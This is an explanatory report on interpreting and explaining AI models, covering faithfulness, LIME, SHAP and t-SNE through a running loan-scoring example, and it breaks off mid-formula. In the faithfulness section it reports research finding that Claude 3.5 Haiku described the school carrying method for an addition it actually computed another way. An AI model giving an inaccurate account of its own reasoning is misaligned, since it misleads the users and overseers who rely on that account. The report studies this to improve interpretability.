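# Interpretation and explanation in AI: analysing a model from outside and explanations the model learns to give

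## What interpretation and explanation mean here

An AI model is a program that turns an input into an output and learned its behaviour from data. No programmer wrote the rules it follows, so finding out why it produced a particular output requires other methods, which are broadly of two kinds. In this report, interpretation means that the model's designers analyse it from outside, with tools that are not part of it. Explanation means that the model gives an account of its own output, through parts it learned in training.

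Suppose a bank uses a neural network to score loan applications. The network takes in details such as an applicant's income, debts and record of late payments, and outputs a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the chance the applicant will default. The bank refuses anyone who scores too high. Both the engineer who must find the network's faults and an applicant the bank has turned down have questions about the network.

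A model can do well on past data and still have learned something dangerous. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, retells the case of a model that assigned pneumonia patients a lower risk of death if they also had asthma. The pattern in the data was real, because asthmatics had received more aggressive treatment. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have withheld the treatment that lowered their risk. A loan network could go wrong similarly. If bank staff used to call borrowers with shaky records every month, those borrowers may have repaid unusually well, and the network will score similar applicants as safe even though staff no longer make the calls.

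The applicant, by contrast, wants to know why they were refused, whether the refusal was fair, and what would have to change for a different answer. Zhong (2026) begins with a person asking these questions in *GFGE*, a framework for describing how people produce explanations of AI systems.

### Why the weights do not answer either of them

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a neural network as layers of connected processing nodes, called neurons because they loosely resemble the ones in brains. Each connection has a strength, called its weight. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by the weight of the connection it arrived through, adds up the results and passes the total to the next layer, usually after a simple adjustment such as replacing a negative total with zero. The numbers that the neurons compute for a given input are the network's activations.

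Training sets the weights. Say the bank has records of 100,000 old loans, including which borrowers defaulted. The weights start as random numbers, so the first scores are worthless. The training program compares a batch of scores with what happened, works out whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would have reduced the error, and shifts each weight a little in that direction. It repeats this until the errors stop shrinking. After that, the weights stay the same for every applicant, while the activations vary.

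Nobody chooses what the neurons in the middle layers respond to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a network that processes images, where the first layers might come to detect edges and basic shapes, and deeper layers combine these into faces or objects. A middle neuron in a loan network may come to detect a pattern that, unlike an edge or a face, has no name.

Printing out every weight will not help the engineer much, because the effect of a weight can depend on the other inputs. Suppose a neuron receives three rescaled numbers: income, with a weight of −1; debt ratio, with a weight of 2; and late payments, with a weight of 1.5. It outputs the weighted total if that is positive, and zero otherwise. For an applicant whose values are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.5, the total is −0.4 + 1.4 + 0.75 = 1.75, so the neuron outputs 1.75. A richer applicant has the same debt ratio and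 late payments but an income value of 2.5, which makes the total −0.35 and the output zero. If the late-payment value rises by 0.2 for both, the first applicant's output rises to 2.05, but the second's stays at zero because the total only reaches −0.05.

That single neuron's output then travels to every neuron in the next layer, where some weights are positive and some negative, so a late payment may push the final score up along one path and down along another. A small network with 20 inputs, two middle layers of 100 neurons each and one output has 2,000 + 10,000 + 100 = 12,100 weights. Large language models, which are networks trained on text to produce text, are far harder to follow. Anthropic writes in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that its models perform billions of computations for every word, and that the strategies encoded in them "arrive inscrutable to us,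 the model's developers". *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021), a survey of methods for language models, counts a printout of all the weights as an account of the whole model, but at arguably the lowest possible level of abstraction.

Simpler models escape some of this. Lenders in the United States rely heavily on scores from FICO, which trains its credit models with logistic regression. This method gives each input one weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability. Lipton reports that FICO named interpretability as a reason for the choice. But even these models can be hard to interpret. In a model of flu risk, the weight on flu vaccination can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes the patient's age. Lipton also argues that a linear model with enough inputs may be harder to understand than a compact neural network.

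### Three claims in one distinction

The line between interpretation and explanation is a working distinction, and it packs together three claims that need not stand or fall together.

The distinction depends on where the account of the model comes from. LIME, a tool that probes a model with altered inputs, runs separately from a network that scores loans, so an engineer can delete it without changing the scores. Attention weights, which set how much each part of an input contributes to a later computation, are part of the model's own calculation, so removing them changes the model.

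The distinction also concerns how the account arises: through analysis after training, or through learning during it. Madsen and colleagues similarly separate post-hoc methods, which people apply to a finished model, from intrinsic methods, which depend on the model's design. Post-hoc methods cannot harm the model's performance, since the model is already complete. But the line between the two is not always clear. Madsen and colleagues class attention as intrinsic, whereas Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*, list it as post-hoc. Both classifications are reasonable, because the model learns to compute its attention weights during training, but people treat them as an account of the output only afterwards.

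On the working distinction, interpretation typically serves designers and explanation typically serves consumers, meaning anyone who uses the model's output or is affected by it. Zhong's account is close to this, with an analyst who interprets the evidence about a system and then gives an explanation to a recipient. But Zhong uses both words for things that people do, and the recipient also interprets the explanation when reading it. Zhong's scheme doesn't require an explanation to come from inside the model. The bank's engineer could use LIME to draft the applicant's refusal letter, and could study attention weights to look for a fault. The claim about audience is therefore the loosest of the three and has many exceptions.

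Many authors use the two words differently from this report, and some treat them as synonyms. *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021) nearly reverses the meanings used here. In that paper, explanations are for the technical staff who debug a system, and interpretations are for the people who make decisions with it.

### What a method needs and how much it covers

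A method is model-agnostic if it works on any model, because it needs only inputs and outputs. *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning (2016)* describes two such approaches: changing the inputs to see how the output changes, and training a simple, readable model on the complicated model's predictions. Some methods do both. In the loan example, an engineer resubmits an application with a lower debt ratio and checks how the score changes. She could do the same if the bank replaced its network with another kind of model.

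A model-specific method depends on a certain internal structure. An engineer who records the activations in the second layer of the loan network is using one, because her method wouldn't work on a model without layers. Madsen and colleagues warn that not all post-hoc methods are model-agnostic. The engineer's recording is post-hoc because it happens after training, but it works only on networks. A technique can also have both model-specific and model-agnostic versions. SHAP, which divides a prediction into contributions from each input, has a general version that needs only queries to the model. Zhong notes that another version, TreeSHAP, uses the structure of decision trees.

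Accounts also differ in how much of the model's behaviour they cover. A local account explains one prediction. For example, this applicant's debt ratio raised the score more than anything else did. A global account describes the model's behaviour as a whole. For example, late payments move the score more than income does across all applicants. Both accounts can be true of the same network. The toy neuron above did not respond to an extra late payment from the richer applicant, and that would hold however much late payments mattered on average. A global account is therefore a poor guide to what the bank should tell one person, and the engineer can learn little about the next thousand applicants from a single local account. She can learn more by combining many local accounts. Madsen and colleagues add an intermediate kind of account, which covers one class of output. For the bank, it might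 describe what the refused applications have in common.

### Faithful and plausible accounts

An account is faithful if it accurately describes how the model reached its output, and plausible if it convinces people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers keep confusing these two properties and that this is dangerous, because an account can easily have one without the other.

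A language model's explanation of its own arithmetic can be plausible but false. Researchers at Anthropic looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59, and found two computations running in parallel. One estimated the rough size of the answer, and the other worked out the last digit exactly. When they asked the model how it had got 95, its reply described the method taught in school, adding the units and carrying the 1. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition from text in which people explain it, but had to develop its own way of adding.

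In the loan case, the false account might be a letter that gives low income as the reason for refusal when the score actually depended on the applicant's postcode. The applicant finds a better-paid job, applies again a year later and is refused again. In Jacovi and Goldberg's example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an account that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. They think a plausible but unfaithful account may be the worst outcome there, and this seems right, since an absurd one would at least put the judge on guard.

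An explanation can also be faithful but unconvincing. AIhub's *Explaining machine learning models for natural language* (2020) imagines an AI system that bases its predictions on the anger of a god of thunder. An explanation that mentions the god would satisfy almost nobody, but it would be faithful, and the system's designer would badly need to hear it.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that asking people whether an account seems right measures its plausibility. It can't show whether the account describes how the model works, because people who already understood the model would not need the account. Better decisions by people who use the account don't show this either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking displays and their results would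 improve, even though the highlighting had nothing to do with how the model worked.

Researchers therefore test faithfulness indirectly, and Jacovi and Goldberg find three assumptions behind the tests. The first is that similar inputs with similar outputs involve similar reasoning, so two nearly identical applicants with the same score should not receive very different reasons. The second is that some parts of the input matter more than others and contribute independently. This is the basis for a simple test, in which erasing the part that the account ranks highest should change the output. Jacovi and Goldberg do not commit to this assumption, and the toy neuron already shows that contributions need not be independent. The third is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. This looks doubtful, because a pocket calculator and Claude 3.5 Haiku both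 get 95 for the same addition, but nobody would expect them to use the same steps. The tests are better at showing that an account is unfaithful than at confirming that it is faithful.

Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any account will be perfectly faithful, since an account short enough to be useful leaves something out. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs. They don't assume that an account is faithful because it comes from inside the model, and they treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that somebody has to verify.

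This is also a legal matter for lenders. American credit rules, which Broniatowski quotes, require a creditor to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", so a letter that is merely plausible does not comply. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, cites mortgage assessment as an example of a field where the law keeps opaque models out, because lenders must be able to explain their decisions.

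Seven cases illustrate these terms. The first is LIME, and the second is t-SNE, which designers use to map a network's activations. The third is attention weights, where the account comes from inside the model. The next three are networks that output a reason with each answer, language models that explain their own answers in words, and models that have learned to describe their internal states. The last is a refused credit application, where the bank owes the applicant reasons however it obtains them. For each case, we ask where the account comes from, whom it serves, whether the method would work on any model, whether it covers one decision or the whole model, and whether it is true of the model.

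## LIME: explaining one prediction from outside the model

LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) presented it in *Why Should I Trust You?* as a way to account for a single prediction by any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into classes. This report calls its output interpretation, despite the name, because LIME runs separately from the model. Researchers have widely adopted it. *Green LIME* (2025) describes a December 2024 database search that found over 1,000 articles with the method's full name in the title, abstract or keywords.

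A model that is too complicated to describe as a whole may behave simply near one input, much as a winding road looks straight for a few metres. LIME fits a simple model, called the surrogate, to imitate the complicated one near that input. The surrogate's weights are the explanation shown to the user.

### How LIME builds its account

Suppose a network gives a restaurant review a 0.9 probability of being positive. LIME first describes the input using features that a person can understand. The network may turn words into long lists of numbers, but LIME represents the review as a row of ones and zeros showing which of its distinct words are present. For a photograph, the features are patches of similar neighbouring pixels, and a zero means that LIME has greyed the patch out. For a table such as the bank's loan records, the usual software divides each column into four ranges with equal numbers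 of records, and the feature is whether an altered application falls in the same range as the original.

Next, LIME makes thousands of copies of the review, deleting a random number of randomly chosen words from each. It runs the network on every copy and records the output. Then it fits the surrogate to the recorded outputs, giving more weight to copies closer to the original, because a copy missing two words is better evidence of how the network behaves near the original review than a copy missing nearly all of them.

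Ribeiro and colleagues write the whole procedure as one formula:

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

Here x is the input, f is the model, and f(x) is the probability the model assigns to the class in question. G is a family of simple models, and g is one of them. The function πₓ measures how close an altered copy is to x, L measures how badly g imitates f near x, and Ω(g) measures how complicated g is. "Argmin" means choosing the g that makes the sum of L and Ω(g) smallest, and that g is the explanation, ξ(x).

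In the version that the paper develops, g is linear: it adds up a weight for each readable feature that is present, usually with a constant, called the intercept. L is a weighted sum of squared errors over all the altered copies:

L = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

Each copy appears here in two forms, as z, which the model can process, and as z′, the row of ones and zeros. The closeness weight is an exponential kernel:

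πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

D is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ is the kernel width. A copy at distance zero has a weight of 1, and the weight falls towards zero as the distance grows. With a small σ, only the nearest copies count. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020) show in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* that, for text, the weight depends only on the share of distinct words LIME has deleted. By their formula, the default settings give a weight of about 0.91 to a copy that has lost a fifth of its words, 0.50 to one that has lost half, and 0.02 to one that has lost nine tenths.

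Ω is zero if g uses at most K features and infinite if it uses more, so LIME's explanation never contains more than K features. Trying every set of K words would take too long, so Ribeiro and colleagues use a shortcut they call K-LASSO. It first selects K words using lasso, a form of regression whose penalty on large weights forces many weights to exactly zero. It then refits the weights of the selected words by ordinary least squares, without the penalty.

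None of these steps depends on what is inside f, so *A Categorisation of Post-hoc Explanations for Predictive Models* (Mitros and Mac Namee, 2018) classifies LIME as a model-agnostic method for explaining single predictions. The drawback is computing time. In 2016, with 5,000 copies, LIME took under three seconds on a laptop to explain one prediction by a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees, here 1,000). It took about ten minutes to explain one prediction by Google's Inception network, which classifies images.

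### Two small examples

The fitting step is easy to check by hand for a two-word review. In this example, all four possible versions count equally and the surrogate has an intercept. The first model's input is "delicious" and "cheap", and the second model's is "not" and "bad".

| Words left | First model | Its surrogate | Second model | Its surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
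| First only | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Second only | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Neither | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.1 |

In this balanced setting, a word's weight is the average output with the word minus the average output without it. For "delicious" that is 0.85 − 0.25 = 0.6, and for "cheap" it is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. The intercept is 0.2. The surrogate matches the model exactly because each word adds the same amount whether or not the other is present.

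The second model gives a high output only when both words are present. Each word gets a weight of 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, and the intercept is −0.1. The surrogate therefore predicts 0.7 for the full review, where the model gives 0.9, and a negative probability for the empty review. No choice of weights would do better, because a sum of separate contributions can't represent an effect that requires both words. *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* gives a real example. A network rated the sentence "This is not bad" as positive because of the combination of "not" and "bad", and LIME gave both words positive weights. A reader who took those weights literally would think "bad" counts as positive on its own.

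The closeness weights change these numbers. Under the default text kernel, a version with one of the two words counts about half as much as the full review, and the empty version counts for almost nothing. If we refit the second model with these closeness weights, each word gets a weight of about 0.8 instead of 0.4. This matches the effect of deleting one word, which lowers the probability by 0.8. But someone who adds the two word weights would expect deleting both words to lower the probability by 1.6, which is impossible.

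Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a linear surrogate may fail where the model is highly non-linear even close to the input. They suggest measuring how well the surrogate fits the altered copies and showing the user the result. This helps in the equally weighted example, where the surrogate is wrong by 0.2 on every version. It helps much less with the default kernel, because the surrogate's one large error is on the empty review, which has very little weight.

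The choice of readable features can also hide the reason for a prediction. In an example from the LIME paper, a model labels photographs as "retro" if they have a sepia tint. The tint covers the whole picture, so no list of patches could reveal it.

### Evidence from the LIME paper

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME finds the features a model uses by applying it to models whose workings they already knew. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees to classify book and DVD reviews as positive or negative, and limited each model to ten words per review. LIME's lists of ten words recovered more than 90% of the words the models had used.

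This is good evidence that LIME can find the right words in simple models. It doesn't test whether the sizes of the weights are right, and it can't show that LIME works equally well on a large network, where nobody has the correct list. Even a correct list would not describe the model's steps. For Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition of 36 and 59, LIME might show that all four digits matter, but it would not reveal the two parallel computations.

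The paper's best-known text example is a classifier that separates newsgroup posts about Christianity from those about atheism. It was right on 94% of the held-out test posts. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The test posts came from the same collection and had the same pattern, so measuring accuracy on them did not reveal the problem.

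Ribeiro and colleagues then tested the classifier on 819 web pages on each subject. Its accuracy fell to 57.3%, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. A second classifier, which they had trained after removing many of the misleading words by hand, scored 69.0% on the web pages but only 88.6% on the newsgroup test. Choosing between the two by their newsgroup scores would therefore have meant picking the one that did worse on the web pages.

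#### Choosing which predictions to show

Reading thousands of local accounts would take too long, so the paper adds SP-LIME (SP stands for "submodular pick"), which selects a few to represent the model. It runs LIME on many inputs and puts the sizes of the weights in a table, with a row for each input and a column for each word. A word's overall importance is the square root of its column total. SP-LIME then looks for the B inputs whose accounts together cover the most importance, counting each word only once. B is the number of accounts a person is willing to read.

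Suppose the importance scores are 3 for "Posting", 2 for "Host", 2 for "church" and 1 for "Re". One account contains "Posting" and "Host", a second contains "Posting" and "Re", and a third contains only "church". SP-LIME first picks the first account, which covers a total score of 5. It then picks the third, which adds 2, because the second would add only 1 with "Posting" already covered. Picking the account that adds the most each time guarantees at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage, though it may not find the best set.

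The result is a sample of local explanations, so it could miss behaviour that none of the chosen inputs reveals. The selection method also suits text best. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin say in their companion paper that they do not know how to extend it to images or tables, so the bank's engineer couldn't simply apply it to loan records.

#### Experiments with people

Each version of the experiment had 100 participants, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They knew something about religion but were not experts in machine learning. Each person saw six posts with the words that mattered most to the two newsgroup classifiers, and chose the classifier they thought would do better in the real world. They were good at picking the better one even when the words came from a cruder method, which deletes the most influential words one after another until the prediction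 changes. Part of the benefit therefore comes from seeing any reasonable list of influential words. Participants did better with LIME, and better still when SP-LIME had chosen the posts.

In another experiment, non-experts improved the worse classifier. Ten people each read ten explanations and marked words that the classifier should ignore, and each person's choices were used to train a new classifier without those words. Five new people then did the same for each of these ten classifiers, which produced 50 more, and another five did so for each of the 50, which produced a final 250. Each round took a person 3.6 minutes on average. When SP-LIME chose the posts, participants removed about 200 words over each sequence of three rounds, and at least half of them agreed on 174 of those. Accuracy on the web pages rose, although none of the participants knew those pages existed.

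The husky and wolf study used a deliberately bad classifier. The researchers trained it on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it learned to detect snow. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. These included a husky in snow that it called a wolf and a wolf without snow that it called a husky. Ten of the students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After they saw the same photographs with LIME's highlighted patches, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

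Jacovi and Goldberg's warning that a helpful explanation need not be faithful applies less here, since the researchers knew that the classifier relied on snow. But the sample was small, and every student looked at the pictures twice, which may have helped a little. The fault was also easy to recognise, because anyone can see that snow is not part of a wolf. If the bank's network relied on a combination of postcode and account age, a list of features would not make the problem nearly as obvious.

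The people in these studies chose, repaired or inspected a classifier, as its designers would. LIME is also meant for other users. In the LIME paper's opening example, a doctor uses a model that predicts flu. LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, and the doctor decides whether to trust the prediction. The paper suggests that machine learning practitioners may cope with a small network of probabilities, while lay people may prefer a few weighted features.

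### Does LIME give the same answer twice?

LIME deletes words at random, so two runs on the same input can produce different lists. *Green LIME* calls this the most frequent criticism of the method. *S-LIME* (2021) trained a random forest on breast cancer data and ran LIME 100 times on one case. Three features appeared consistently, but the rest of the list varied considerably. If a bank used LIME to draft refusal letters, an applicant who asked twice might get different reasons.

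There are several remedies, but each has a drawback. An engineer can fix the random seed, the number that starts the random draws, so that every run is identical. This only hides the problem, because another seed would have given another list. She can make the list more stable by using more altered copies, but *S-LIME* points out that it is hard to know in advance how many she needs. More copies also take longer, since most of LIME's running time goes on queries to the model, and *BayLIME* (2020) found that cutting the number of queries made repeated runs less consistent. She can also skip the random copies and use only real training records near the input. *OptiLIME* (2020) notes that this is stable but may approximate the model badly where records are few, as they may be around the unusual applicants whose cases most need checking.

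Recent work has not removed the problem. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (November 2026) tests what happens when an engineer replaces exact ages with age bands. It first measures how much each tool's results vary between repeated runs. Rerunning LIME changed its ranking of features more than the age bands did. The age bands changed the importance of age by more than this background noise in only two of six conditions with LIME, but in all six with SHAP, its main rival. An engineer who compares LIME's lists before and after such a change may therefore be looking mostly at noise.

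### How wide is the neighbourhood?

Even with unlimited copies, LIME's explanation depends on the kernel width. In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) analysed a version of LIME for tables mathematically. They applied it to the model f(x) = 10x₁ − 10x₂, which ignores eight further features. The first two features matter equally, in opposite directions. With a width of 1 and 10,000 samples, LIME gave them weights of about 11.4 and −4.1, and gave the others roughly zero. It found the right features and directions, but the sizes were misleading. Changing the width to 0.53 made the second feature's weight disappear.

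Their general results for linear models are also mixed. LIME's weights are proportional to the model's true rate of change in each feature, and they stabilise as the number of samples grows. But the constant of proportionality differs between features, some widths can make LIME miss a feature that matters, and the surrogate's prediction for the original input generally differs from the model's. They advise against reading much into the sizes of the weights. In a follow-up, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) studied the default software for tables and again found that LIME ignores features that a linear model doesn't use. They also found artefacts that may mislead when the model, like a decision tree, divides the inputs into regions and gives one output for each.

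LIME has the same weakness on text. Mardaoui and Garreau tracked the weight of the word "came" in one example as they changed the width. The weight was negative at a width of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2. The default is 0.25, and they know of no principled way to choose the width. Their results for one of their test models are more reassuring. The model outputs 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". Over 100 runs with the default settings, LIME gave large weights to these three words and almost none to the others. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) similarly finds that LIME's explanations for images make sense when the model is linear or a simple shape detector.

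These proofs cover models that people can already understand directly, so LIME is hardly needed for them. The proofs still matter because if a method explains a simple model wrongly, we have little reason to trust it on a complicated one. An engineer can run LIME at several widths and disregard any weight that changes sign.

Another objection is that the altered copies can be unrealistic. A review without half its words is barely language, and an altered loan application may combine a very low income with enormous debts in a way that no real applicant does. The network was never trained on such cases, so its outputs for them may be arbitrary. *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025) raises this objection to LIME and to common versions of SHAP, but also offers the reply that these tools are meant to describe how the model behaves across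 all possible inputs, not only realistic ones. That is more useful to an engineer looking for weaknesses than to an applicant. A developer can also build a model that deliberately misleads such tools.

### SHAP and the limits of feature attribution

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, which calculates each feature's contribution using Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings fairly. A feature's contribution is the average change in the model's output when that feature is added, taken over every order in which the features could be added. In the "not bad" example, the first word added changes nothing and the second adds 0.8, so each word gets an average of 0.4. LIME with equal weighting gave the same weights, but SHAP starts from the empty review's 0.1, and 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.4 gives exactly the model's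 0.9. Lundberg and Lee proved that only one method of this additive type has a certain set of desirable properties, which include adding up exactly to the model's output. The computation grows very quickly with the number of features, so in practice SHAP approximates the Shapley values. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) describes how Kernel SHAP, the general version, does this using a linear LIME.

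SHAP is often more stable than LIME. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) found this on synthetic data. But stable attributions can still mislead, as Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022). Their theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A complete method's attributions add up to the difference between this output and the average output over some comparison group. A linear method treats each feature on its own if the model just adds up separate functions of each feature. SHAP has both properties. LIME is outside the theorem because its weights generally do not add up to that difference.

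Suppose two networks score loan applicants on income alone. Both give one applicant a default risk of 0.6 and have an average score of 0.4. Completeness requires an attribution of 0.2 for income in both. Yet a small pay rise could lower her score in one network and raise it in the other, because the 0.2 contains no information about the slope at her income. Bilodeau and colleagues show that such pairs exist for any input, any feature and any two kinds of local behaviour, provided the models can be moderately complicated, as ordinary neural networks can. Someone who sees only the attributions therefore cannot be sure of doing better than a random guess about which way to change a feature.

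The theorem concerns the worst case, and networks trained in practice might behave better. The paper therefore also reports tests on five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three image datasets, with ten networks trained on each. The tests measured how well attributions could predict which way the output would move if a feature rose, or whether it would move much at all. The true answer came from changing the feature and running the network again. SHAP was close to random guessing almost everywhere. LIME did much better than chance on some of the tabular tasks but not on others, and on images every method was near chance. LIME probably benefits from being local, because the questions were local too.

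Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that people should decide what they want to know and then query the model directly. In one of their examples, an engineer asks whether a watermark covering ten pixels affects a model's output. If the output cannot change too abruptly, the engineer could detect a real effect more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms, using roughly 20,000 queries. That is only four times the 5,000 that LIME uses by default for text. The bank's engineer already queries her model directly when she resubmits an application with a lower debt ratio.

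*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a different limit. When features are collinear, meaning they carry overlapping information, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Suppose the bank records both annual income and monthly salary. One network may rely on the first and an equally accurate one on the second. A ranking that is faithful to each network will then change when the bank retrains, even if its decisions stay much the same. The limit applies to LIME too, because the proof doesn't depend on the type of model or on how the ranking is produced.

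Agreement among several attribution tools may not be a good reason to trust them. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026), from October, applied SHAP and other attribution methods to features extracted from inside a model, then intervened on those features to see which ones affected the output. Closer agreement among the methods did not mean closer agreement with the measured effects. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), there is no "ground-truth attribution" to compare with, so tools can agree and still be wrong.

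### How designers read the results

All of this assumes that the person reading the numbers understands them. Kaur, Nori and colleagues tested this assumption with data scientists in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020). Participants examined a model that predicts from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Some used SHAP, and others used a generalised additive model, which has a separate curve for each feature so that people can read it directly. The study did not test LIME.

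In the first study, the researchers watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company. They had set up six common problems for the participants to find. For example, they changed the recorded age to 38 for a tenth of the high earners, which made the model's predictions jump at that age. Participants found 2.5 of the six problems on average, and only four of the 11 noticed the age problem. Yet they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One participant saw the jump at 38 and concluded, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Some trusted the tools because they were public and popular.

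A survey of 197 data scientists followed. About half saw charts on which the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants had less confidence in the model than the others did, so they were not ignoring the content of the charts. But they were no more likely to voice suspicions, and they rated the model about as ready for deployment. Only 18.3% of all participants rated its readiness low. Participants read the additive model's charts more accurately than SHAP's, which is a point in favour of models that are readable from the start.

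LIME's lists of words are simpler than SHAP's charts, so people may misread them less often. But Kaur et al. (2024) cite several later studies in which practitioners and lay users misused interpretability tools and trusted them too much. In the husky study, students trusted a bad classifier less after seeing LIME's explanations. The data scientists Kaur and colleagues studied had a harder task, because the faults looked like ordinary facts about income, and many used the charts to explain the faults away.

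## t-SNE: mapping what a network has learned

LIME needs only a model's inputs and outputs. An engineer with access to the inside of a network can also study its activations, but there are too many to read. If a middle layer of the loan network has 100 neurons, each applicant produces a list of 100 numbers there, and 10,000 applicants produce a million. t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) draws each applicant as a dot on a flat map, placing applicants with similar lists close together as far as possible. The engineer can then colour the dots by income, postcode or whether the applicant repaid, and look for unexpected groups.

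### What researchers learned from maps of an Atari player

A deep Q-network (DQN) learns to play Atari video games from the screen image and the score. It estimates the value of each possible move, meaning how much reward will follow. In *Graying the black box*, Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016) recorded the 512 activations in the network's last hidden layer at 120,000 moments of play. They reduced each list to 50 numbers with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the data vary most, and ran t-SNE on the result.

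The dots had no labels, so to find out what the groups meant, the researchers wrote programs that extracted facts from each screen, such as the position of the ball, and coloured the dots by these facts. Clicking on a dot showed the corresponding screen and a saliency map, which marks the pixels that most affect the network's estimate.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. A good strategy is to dig a tunnel through one side of the wall so that the ball gets above it and destroys bricks from there. Three groups on the map contained moments when the DQN was digging a tunnel on the left, and once play entered these groups, it stayed in them until the tunnel was complete. Another group came from a bug in the game software that let the ball through an unfinished tunnel. The network assigned those moments values as high as those with a finished tunnel.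 When the researchers coloured the map by time, they also found that with only a few bricks left, the ball kept bouncing in a fixed pattern without hitting any of them, and the DQN did not break out of it.

In Seaquest, a submarine rescues divers and must surface for air. The DQN scored about 5,000 points, compared with about 100,000 for human experts. Its t-SNE map separated moments by oxygen level and by whether the submarine was carrying a diver, but the network did not estimate a higher value when a diver was on board or within reach. Saliency maps suggested that the network sometimes mistook divers for enemies, and the submarine shot at them.

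The network takes several consecutive frames as input, so at the start of a game the software fills in the missing frames with zeros. These opening moments formed small, separate clusters on the t-SNE map, and the network gave them wrong values. Zahavy and colleagues suggested filling in the missing frames with copies of a real frame instead.

The researchers used the map to decide where to look, but they needed the screens, the colours and the saliency maps to work out what they had found. To test whether groups based on the map matched the stages of play, they used the groups to build a simplified model of each game. None of 10,000 models built from random groups scored better on all the measures they used. This is encouraging, but random groups are easy to beat, and the grouping method already favoured keeping consecutive moments together.

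### How t-SNE draws the map

Van der Maaten and Hinton (2008), in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, begin by turning distances into probabilities. Suppose each point picks another point as its neighbour at random, with a strong preference for close ones. The probability that point i picks point j is

p(j|i) = exp(−d(i,j)² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−d(i,k)² / 2σᵢ²)

Here d(i,j) is the distance between the two lists of activations, and the sum in the denominator runs over every point k other than i, so that point i's probabilities add up to 1. σᵢ sets how quickly the probability falls with distance.

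The engineer does not set σᵢ directly. She chooses a perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours each point should have. Formally it is 2 to the power H, where H is the entropy of the point's probabilities in bits. A point that divides its probability evenly among 30 others has a perplexity of exactly 30, and typical choices lie between 5 and 50. For each point, t-SNE searches for the σᵢ that produces the chosen perplexity, which makes σᵢ small where points are dense and large where they are sparse. It then combines the two directions into one number per pair, with n as the number of points:

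pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n

The map has its own version of these probabilities. If yᵢ is the position of dot i, then

qᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / Σ (1 + ‖yₖ − yₗ‖²)⁻¹

where the sum runs over all pairs of different dots. This curve is a Student t-distribution with one degree of freedom, which gives the method its "t". An earlier method, SNE, used the same bell-shaped curve on the map as in the data, and its dots crowded together in the middle. A flat map simply has too little room. In ten dimensions, 11 points can all be equally far from one another, but on a sheet of paper only three can.

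The t-distribution leaves more room on the map because it falls more slowly with distance than the bell curve. Before the division by the sum, a similarity of 0.01 corresponds to a map distance of about 2.1 under the bell curve exp(−d²), but about 10 under the t-distribution. Moderately different points can therefore sit far apart, which leaves gaps between groups.

t-SNE measures the mismatch between the two sets of probabilities with the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

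C = Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

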